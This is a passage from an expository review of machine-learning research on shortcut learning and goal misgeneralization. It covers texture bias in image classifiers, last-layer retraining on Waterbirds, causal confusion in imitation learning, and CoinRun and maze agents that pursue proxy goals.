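By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. Newer training methods more than doubled the accuracy it kept without local shape. But some other networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet, did no better than the basic ResNet-50.

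The results also depend on the subject of the images. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most datasets (chest X-rays, already grey, were the exception). On aerial and satellite images, the networks depended more on texture than in the other two fields. This makes sense, because a field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a pattern. The same architecture can therefore come to rely on very different cues, depending on which are informative in its training data.

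Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute the finding about local shape because shuffling 36 tiles might destroy more information than smoothing does. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate how much each distortion reduces the differences between categories, then compared distortions that reduced them about equally. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was.

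This is a fair criticism, but the result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues also used different distortions, rather than because of the matching. They used Gaussian blur for texture and a smooth warping of the picture for shape. Even at the sample settings they tried before matching, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under warping. Burgert and colleagues had already found that Gaussian blur also removes a good deal of shape. On their scale, it left 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for a typical setting of the filter they preferred. The worse performance under blur is therefore not due only to lost texture.

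### What is left of the texture claim

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe other problems with the original score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network with 8% accuracy on shapes and 2% on textures gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When all the ImageNet labels were allowed instead of a shortlist, networks classified the shape correctly in only 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. On a new set of cleaner images, which present shape and texture separately, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But half of the new categories have distinctive shapes and half have distinctive textures, which may itself push the score towards the middle.

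A network can also have a high shape bias without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely changed this score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar result: a network trained on stylised images did about as well on shuffled tiles as an ordinary one, although a network that relied on overall shape should do much worse.

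Doshi and colleagues' results are also a clear example of underspecification. Two networks of the same general design had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%, but one solved 24% of the anagram pairs and the other, which had learned from pictures paired with text, solved 78%.

When shape and texture conflict in Geirhos and colleagues' images, convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet follow texture much more often than people do, but different training data can reverse this. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that convolutional networks have a fixed texture bias, and researchers still dispute whether texture or local shape matters more in ordinary photographs. For the comparison with agents, the most useful part of the debate may be the distinction between preference and reliance. Moving the coin away from the end of the level also forces a choice, so it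 shows whether the agent follows the coin or the end of the level when they are apart, but not how much each contributed to its behavior when they were together.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier that fails on waterbirds over land may never have learned what waterbirds look like. Alternatively, it may have learned this but given more weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished these explanations by testing networks on the same birds against plain grey. They also varied how often bird and background matched in training:

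| Training images | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With fewer mismatched images in training, accuracy drops steeply on land and water backgrounds but hardly changes on grey. Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognises them almost perfectly when grey replaces the land.

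The explanation lies in how such a network is built. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that these scores are close to a simple sum:

$$\text{score}(\text{image}) \approx \text{score}(\text{bird}) + \text{score}(\text{background})$$

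A gull in a bamboo forest gets the wrong label when the forest counts more strongly towards "landbird" than the gull does towards "waterbird".

If the features are good and only the last layer's weights are wrong, replacing those weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the network's last layer, froze the rest, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

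Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, and a simplified linear model from Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) helps explain why. In this model, the features are independent of one another once the class is known, and the best weight for a feature that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ is

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A background that matches in 95% of images gets a weight of 2.9. If the network's bird features indicate the right class in 90% of images, they get a weight of 2.2. When the two disagree, the network follows the background, which is more often right on data like the training data. Giving weight to the background is then a correct use of the training evidence, and removing that weight lowers accuracy wherever the correlation still holds. This justification would not apply to a network that could recognise every bird perfectly.

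Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have learned bird features before seeing any Waterbirds images. To check that the result didn't depend on this, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. The label always followed the bottom half. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the network's accuracy on its worst group was 0%. Yet when the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, a new last layer could still tell the two apart accurately using the network's existing features, so the network had learned the intended feature despite ignoring it. A new last layer worked much less well for cars and trucks, which are harder to learn, unless the digit failed to match the label in at least a small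 share of the training images.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise says that last-layer retraining works only if ordinary training has learned both the core and the spurious features. It seems to correct texture bias only partly. Retraining just the last layer on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on them.

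The method also needs images in which the bird and the background don't match. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests without any such images, last-layer retraining reached 15.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The network can learn to recognise a waterbird without seeing one on land, but without mismatched images, nothing in the data indicates that the bird should count for more than the background.

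The retraining results matter for the comparison with agents because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning would make the system perform the intended task well. Fitting one new layer on a small set of images is a little tuning by most standards, so the waterbird classifier meets this part of the definition. It already has the ability it needs but leaves it largely unused. Without the retraining experiment, a lack of capability would explain its errors just as well.

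The parallel is still imperfect. The coin agent uses the skills it keeps, such as jumping over obstacles, to reach the wrong place, whereas the classifier mostly doesn't use its ability to recognise birds. The closest equivalent in the agent would be an ability to locate the coin and steer towards it. Dodging enemies on the way to the end of the level doesn't prove that the agent has that ability.

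### What a planted cue can establish

The experimenter can put the same bird on two backgrounds, so if the network's answer changes, the background must be the cause. Ordinary photographs rarely support such a firm causal conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task by having the network name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature, and got similar results.

The same control makes the benchmark useless for estimating how common such correlations are, because Sagawa and colleagues chose both the 95% match and backgrounds as different as an ocean and a bamboo forest. Tests on models that never trained on Waterbirds are slightly more informative, since any link those models make between birds and scenery must come from elsewhere. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP got 31.5% accuracy in its worst group, and that Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text,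 got 70.6% even when told to ignore the background. But CLIP's accuracy over the whole test set was only 60%, so it may simply have been bad at sorting birds into these two classes.

Results on Waterbirds also cannot show that a classifier has a goal. The classifier gives one answer per picture, and its answer does not affect which picture comes next, so "it is trying to detect water" and "its last layer gives a large weight to water" predict the same answers. An agent, by contrast, can meet an obstacle on the way to its apparent goal, and an observer can see whether it finds a way around.

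## Experiments on imitation: copying the brake light

A cloned driver's actions affect what it sees next, unlike a waterbird classifier's predictions. The link between the brake light and braking can therefore break as soon as the network starts driving, even if the road, the car and the weather stay the same.

### What the expert responds to

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. At time $t$ the learner observes a state $X^t$, made up of variables $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$, and the expert takes an action $A^t$. Only some of the variables, such as the pedestrian's position, have arrows to the action. The others are nuisance variables, which do not affect the expert's action but may still predict it. They can predict it because the previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence the whole current state. For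 example, if a driver was braking a moment ago, the brake light is on and the pedestrian is usually still in the road.

Cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of each action when the recorded state was $X$. De Haan and colleagues argue that the target should be $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of each action if someone set the state to $X$ from outside. For the brake light on its own, the two probabilities are very different. In the recordings, the driver is nearly always braking when the light is on. But if a mechanic switched the light on and off at random, the driver would brake no more often than usual when it was on. A network that takes over the driving is in some ways like the mechanic, since its actions now determine the state. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets $p(A \mid do(X))$ right everywhere must have the correct causal arrows.

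Recordings of an expert may not be enough to reveal which variables cause its actions. The researchers tested this in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The expert used the car's position and velocity, and the researchers added the previous action as a nuisance variable. Position carried 0.38 bits of information about the expert's next action, velocity 0.71 bits and the previous action 0.65 bits. A standard method of causal discovery then measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action ($Z^t$) are known. The results were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, which would suggest that the expert responds to none of the three. The method fails here because the simulated physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action fix the current state exactly and the current state adds no information.

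### Lower error, worse play

The main experiments used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, one network also received the previous action as an extra number, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one network saw the previous action as a small digit on the screen, while the other saw the ordinary screen.

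Both networks predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they had to act, the network that wasn't given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The network that was given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, this second network predicted the held-out actions better than the first and still scored lower, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the result.

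De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received a record of where the car had been. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better.

| | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
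|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

History should help a driver because a single image doesn't show the car's speed, but history also reveals what the driver has just been doing. The network with history predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but drove little more than half as far. De Haan and colleagues consider worse performance with more information a telltale symptom of causal confusion. This result is weaker evidence than their own experiments because Wang's team did not deliberately add the nuisance variable, and the table doesn't show which part of the history the network relied on.

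### Searching for the expert's causes

The proposed remedy starts by training one network to imitate the expert under every possible set of causes. A candidate set $G$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each variable. For each training example, the program draws a random $G$ and blanks out the variables marked zero:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G])$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists. The network $f$ also receives $G$, so that it can distinguish a missing variable from one whose value is zero. After training, changing $G$ turns the same network into a different policy, such as one that ignores the brake light.

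The next stage is to find the best $G$. The demonstrations can't settle this, because a policy that uses the nuisance variable predicts them just as well. One option is to let the policies act:

1. Choose a candidate set, favouring variables that have seemed useful so far.
2. Run the corresponding policy for one episode and record its total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of the rewards on the entries of $G$, which gives each variable a weight.
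4. Use the weights to choose the next candidate, and at the end keep the most probable set.

The regression makes the search feasible because thirty variables give $2^{30}$ candidate sets, about a billion, whereas the regression has only 30 weights to fit. But it assumes that each variable helps or hurts independently of the others.

The other option is to ask the expert. The program runs a mixture of the policies, picks the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each candidate set by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

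On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by acting identified the true causes. Within tens of episodes, it closed most of the performance gap with the network that never received the previous action. GAIL, a rival method that trains in the environment until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The search also improved play in all three Atari games, but unlike pure imitation, it needs rewards.

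Querying the expert also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method of this kind. DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the answers. It needed tens of thousands of queries on Hopper. Expert queries didn't help in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

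Both versions depend on disentangled inputs, meaning that each variable must be either a cause or a nuisance and not a mixture. Pixels don't meet this condition, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself cost some performance. They tested the condition by rotating MountainCar's three variables so that each number mixed all of them. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the policies acted, and from −140 to −165 when the expert answered questions. (The car loses a point for every step it takes to reach the top.)

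As with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, correcting the error requires evidence that the original data lacks, which here comes from rewards or new answers from the expert.

### The copycat problem

A learner can copy the previous action even when nothing displays it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The driver brakes in every frame until the change and accelerates in every frame after it. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in all but one of these frames, yet it would never move off if it were driving the car.

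Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the last action from its inputs. They tested for it on six simulated robots. The learner received only the current and previous joint positions, from which it could estimate velocities but also the last action. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six tasks, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. On the Hopper task, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more a clone's predictability exceeded the expert's, the further its performance tended to fall short, though six tasks is a small sample. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some clones that were supposed to run never started.

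Access to the previous moment still improved the clone's score on five of the six tasks, because the velocities were useful. A clone can lose a good deal to copying and still gain from its history overall, so worse performance with more information is not a reliable test for copying.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues add an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. The previous action is often also the correct next action, so removing all information about it would remove information the policy needs. They therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, so that the policy loses only what its features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. On Hopper, this raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Adding a limit on how much information the features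 could carry raised it to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

The policy that scored 683 had about ten times the held-out prediction error of the one that scored 293. A developer who chose between them by held-out error, the usual method, would have picked the lower-scoring policy.

Wen and colleagues also tested the search over candidate causes on the four tasks with small enough inputs. The search scored below plain cloning with history on all four, although some of the differences were small. They attribute this to a failure to disentangle the inputs. Dinesh Jayaraman co-wrote both papers, so the result does not come from a rival group.

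### Showing the learner where to look

More recent work gets the missing information from the people who give the demonstrations. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They then trained networks to imitate the players, with a penalty whenever the network's internal activity was concentrated in parts of the screen where the player wasn't looking:

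$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation error, the second measures the mismatch with the player's gaze, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

Plain cloning scored lower in all 15 games when the screen displayed the previous action. The loss ranged from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack. With the action displayed, the gaze penalty improved on plain cloning by an average of 27.1%, but in 11 games the score was still below that of plain cloning on the ordinary screen. The penalty also improved scores by 13.0% on the ordinary screen, so part of its benefit is unrelated to this shortcut. In a driving simulator, where the researchers added no artificial shortcut, it improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

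Gaze can steer a network away from a digit in the corner because the digit occupies a particular place in the image. It is less useful when the shortcut lies in the relation between successive frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design their method for the copycat problem.

People can also point out the relevant objects. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a robot arm that learns to put a coffee cup under a machine. If a bowl is always to the left of the cup in the demonstrations, the arm may learn to go to a position beside the bowl. In their tests of existing methods, some robots did learn to depend on the bowl and could not make coffee without it. In their method, *CIVIL*, the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and describes the task in words, and this information is used to filter the robot's camera images. In their user study, this reduced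 the total time needed to train the robot, despite the extra work for the teacher.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures described by de Haan and colleagues have little to do with causality. The supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and the learner can observe the variables through which these affect the expert. By the standard definition, a state and an action are unconfounded when

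$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

This equation holds in the experiments when $s$ is the whole state, but not when $s$ is the brake light alone. But the network's input also includes the road. Sometimes the light is still on when the pedestrian has just reached the pavement, and the driver releases the brake. With enough such frames, a network trained by ordinary prediction would learn to do the same.

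On this view, covariate shift driven by feedback causes the problem. A mistaken action changes the next input, which makes another mistake more likely. The learner relies on the previous action because it has too little data, or because no policy it can represent matches the expert's exactly. Its errors are rare on the recordings but concentrated where they do the most harm, such as when the light turns green.

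A standard result explains how much harm feedback can do. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in the kind of state that the expert visited. One mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. A mistake at the first of $T$ steps can then cost $T$ steps, a mistake at the second can cost $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore grow with the square of $T$:

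$$\text{expected wrong steps} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

If the mistake rate is instead $\varepsilon$ in the states that the learner reaches, the expected number of mistakes is only $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1 over 100 steps, and 40 and 0.2 over 200 steps. DAgger achieves linear growth by training on the learner's own states, but it requires an expert to label them.

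Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data will drive $\varepsilon$ to zero and plain cloning is sufficient.
- In the hard regime, it cannot, and there are states that the expert never visits. Only further access to the expert will prevent quadratic growth.
- In between, the learner still can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. The recordings then include some examples of how to recover from a mistake.

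For the middle regime, they propose running the learner in a simulator to estimate how much more often it reaches each state than the expert did, then giving more weight to the expert's recorded actions in the states the learner reaches more often. They prove that this restores linear growth if the weights are accurate and the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss.

Their experiments support the claim that many benchmarks fall into the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. Adding the previous action to the inputs made little difference on MountainCar (−105.4). On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it reduced the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, though scores varied widely between runs.

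This is good evidence that the failure isn't inevitable, but MountainCar is the only one of de Haan and colleagues' five tasks for which Spencer and colleagues report a score with the previous action added. The effect clearly occurs in Atari games, as the later results from all 15 games confirm. But limited data would also produce those results, so they don't show which diagnosis is right. The best evidence for Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis may be de Haan and colleagues' own learning curves. On some tasks, the network with the previous action caught up when it had enough demonstrations, as it should if the inputs contained the necessary information all along.

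### When something is hidden

Spencer and colleagues accept that de Haan and colleagues would be right if the expert responded to something the learner could not observe. In that case, even infinite data would not be enough. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) show in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that methods for covariate shift can't solve this problem.

Their simplest example has a single decision, so errors cannot build up. A traveller must choose between two routes. The exposed route succeeds only when there is no wind, while the sheltered one succeeds three quarters of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert can't detect the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time.

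The imitator can't sense which way it is facing. It has a compass that gives the right answer in calm air and the wrong one in wind. When the compass indicates the exposed route, there are two possibilities. Either the air is calm and the expert is facing the exposed route, which has probability $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$, or the wind is blowing and the expert is facing the sheltered one, which has probability $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$. The expert therefore took the exposed route in

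$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/6} = \frac{3}{5}$$

of these cases. The same calculation shows that when the compass indicates the sheltered route, the expert took it in 6/7 of cases. An imitator that wants to match the expert as often as possible should follow the compass both times. The table gives the chance of success before and after the weather changes.

| Policy | Wind a quarter of the time | Wind three quarters of the time |
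|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Follow the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Ignore the compass, take the sheltered route two thirds of the time | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Always take the sheltered route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

In the original weather, the imitator does about six percentage points worse with the compass than without it, a gap that would be easy to overlook. In the windier place, it does almost 19 points worse. The compass is usually wrong there, and the imitator tends to follow it down the exposed route exactly when the wind is blowing.

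Giving some demonstrations more weight than others doesn't help, because following the compass is the best guess for each reading separately, however much that reading counts. Tagor and colleagues prove this for plain cloning and for a class of methods that reweight states, and the argument also applies to the weighting that Spencer and colleagues propose. The right answer for a given reading has changed. In the windier place, an expert behaving exactly as before would take the sheltered route in 6/7 of the cases where the compass indicates the exposed one. This is concept shift, as in the example of the shorts and the ice cream. Fresh demonstrations from the windier place would reveal it, but the proof concerns learners that have only the old ones.

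The same thing happened in a larger simulation, where a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in the wind. Plain cloning with the compass never reached the goal once the wind had changed. Without the compass, it succeeded in 77.9% of attempts in the medium-sized maze, compared with 87.6% for the expert. Three more sophisticated methods also failed every time if they used the compass, although under the original wind they had done about as well with it as without it. The effect was smaller for a simulated humanoid with a misleading vibration sensor, which succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with the sensor and 10.4% without it. In all of these tests, the researchers had built the confounding themselves and gave the algorithm the causal graph, which a developer with a real robot would have to work out first.

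Some cases cannot be fixed with demonstrations alone. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study an expert whose actions depend on a context that is missing from the recordings, though the learner can observe it when it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two kinds of patient and two treatments, and that the records show the first treatment 70% of the time. Perhaps 70% of the patients were of the first kind and the expert gave them the first treatment and everyone else the second, or perhaps only 30% were of the first kind and the expert did the opposite. The records would be identical in both cases, so the learner would have to guess, and if it guessed wrong it would give every patient the wrong treatment.

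The paper proves that this can happen when the context affects the reward but not how the situation develops, and the mix of contexts in the recordings is unknown. If the context affects only how the situation develops, and the recordings include every context that the learner will meet, imitation can succeed. A learner that also receives rewards can still use the recordings safely.

### Two problems under one name

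"Causal confusion" therefore covers two problems. The first is shortcut learning, in which the learner can observe whatever the expert responds to but relies on something else that predicts the recorded actions nearly as well. The brake light, the digit on the Pong screen and the bowl beside the cup are examples, and so is copying when the learner can also observe what should make it change its action. The recordings contain only a few cases that distinguish the two cues. If a driver brakes for 50 frames at a time, for example, the light is off in only 2% of braking frames. Waterbirds on land are similarly rare in the Waterbirds training set. Feedback makes the resulting errors more serious than a classifier's, but it doesn't change why the network learned the rule.

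In the other problem, the expert responds to something the learner can't observe. This is not shortcut learning in the four-step sense, because the first step requires competing rules that fit the data equally well, and here they don't. In the route example, following the compass matches the expert's choice 75% of the time, while the best rule that ignores the compass matches it 67% of the time.

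The two are easy to mix up because removing an input helps with both. Practice in the environment is a better way to tell them apart. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action, since a learner that practises soon experiences the consequences of copying itself. In the medium-sized maze, GAIL succeeded in 74.1% of attempts without the compass and in none with it, because it had practised under the old wind, when the compass was still reliable.

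Imitation experiments that fall under the first problem support the first four steps of the claim of a shared mechanism. They give much weaker support to the fifth, that an agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A car that never starts moving and a walker that falls over are capability failures. The robot arm comes closer to pursuing a proxy goal if it reaches smoothly and accurately for a spot beside the bowl when the cup is somewhere else.

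## Experiments on reinforcement learning: the coin and the end of the level

Agents trained by reinforcement learning provide more plausible examples of proxy goals than behavioral clones do, because many of these agents stay competent when conditions change but use their skills to reach the wrong place.

### The coin experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of how well agents handle levels they haven't played before. It was only later used to study goals. A program builds each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Some of the obstacles move, and a level ends when the agent's character dies, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. CoinRun already put the coin at the end of every level, so Langosco and colleagues, unlike the makers of Waterbirds, only had to break a correlation and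 didn't have to create it first.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. Its network received only the current screen and had no memory. The variety of levels matters because an agent trained on too few tends to memorise sequences of moves and then fail on new levels. They therefore suggest that goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. CoinRun meets both conditions because its levels vary in layout and obstacles but not in where the coin is.

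For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, and counted how often the agent got to the end of the level without it. An agent that runs to the end will hit some coins by accident, so they also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. The agent that had trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline. Seeing the coin must therefore have changed its path at least occasionally, even though it often ran straight past.

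The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried above zero, greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. If these runs also used 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

### Later runs of the same game

At least three other teams have since trained their own CoinRun agents, and all three found that the agents head for the end of the level. Their results differ on whether the coin has any effect.

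Shah and colleagues used a different training method, a network with memory, and ten separate training runs. When they made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed. They infer that it collected coins only by running into them by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the original agent, which did better than the invisible-coin baseline. But the two teams used different agents and different measures, so each may be right about its own agent.

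In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the original training recipe and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but the trained agent is also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the gap without any attraction to the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The agent's score is quite different from the one in the original paper, but one of that paper's authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the original had used a different baseline. The discrepancy therefore comes from the scoring and doesn't overturn the finding.

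It is also unclear whether the agent's network registers the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a more capable agent for help whenever it was uncertain. It asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and rarely when it passed the coin.

They then trained two programs to decide at each step whether the more capable agent should take over. The first program received the screen image, and it handed over control in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the features that the original agent's network had computed from the screen. It handed over control in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's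 features don't represent the coin.

That would be an important difference from the waterbird classifier, which had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The evidence is indirect, though, because the second helper may have done well enough by detecting ledges, without using any available information about the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's features, much as Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Waterbirds.

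### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. (In another maze, the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape, and usually followed colour.)

They then weakened the correlation by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. Larger regions made correct generalization more likely, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The Waterbirds results make it less surprising, because classifiers relied on the background even though it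 matched the bird in only 95% of training images.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed one of these mouse networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region. They chose about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach it. The mouse tended to go to nearby cheese. Because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, neither goal alone describes it well.

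The researchers also found where the network represents the cheese's location. A convolutional network passes information along in grids of numbers, called channels. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels, and in 11 of them the high values track the cheese's position in the maze. To check that these 11 channels affect what the mouse does, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the mouse to a spot they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels.

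So this mouse represents the cheese and uses that information, though not always. The contrast with Trinh and colleagues' coin agent may come from the training levels. The cheese moved around within its region, so the mouse had to locate it after reaching the corner. The coin was always right next to the wall, so the agent could collect it every time without recognising it. If so, "goal misgeneralization" covers both agents that have learned only a proxy and agents that have learned the intended goal alongside one.

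### When the proxy is a means

In the Keys and Chests maze, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Keys therefore help the agent earn the reward, whereas the end of the level and the corner do nothing to produce the coin or the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

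In the training mazes, keys were scarce, so almost any key could be turned into reward. In the test mazes, half of them were useless. The agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, which lowered its return because rewards lose value with delay. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right of the screen. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this objective because keys offer more frequent success than chests.

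This doesn't fit the usual description of causal confusion, in which a system mistakes a correlate or an effect for a cause. Keys are a cause of reward, and the agent's mistake is to keep collecting them when more can't help.

The proxy goal is also harder to define exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, suggest a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. But an agent with the intended goal would want keys too, and would sometimes make a detour to pick up several at once. The two goals therefore differ in how far the agent should go for a key, which depends on the layout of each maze. As an approximation, they divided the mazes by the number of keys and chests. The goals mostly coincide when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, because every key is potentially useful, whereas at least seven keys are wasted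 when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

A similar-looking failure can have a different cause. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to get to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward in Keys and Chests was correct, whereas this agent had trained on a learned reward function that rewarded it for being in a promising position as well as for succeeding, so its reward favoured staying on the ladder.

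### How rare is too rare?

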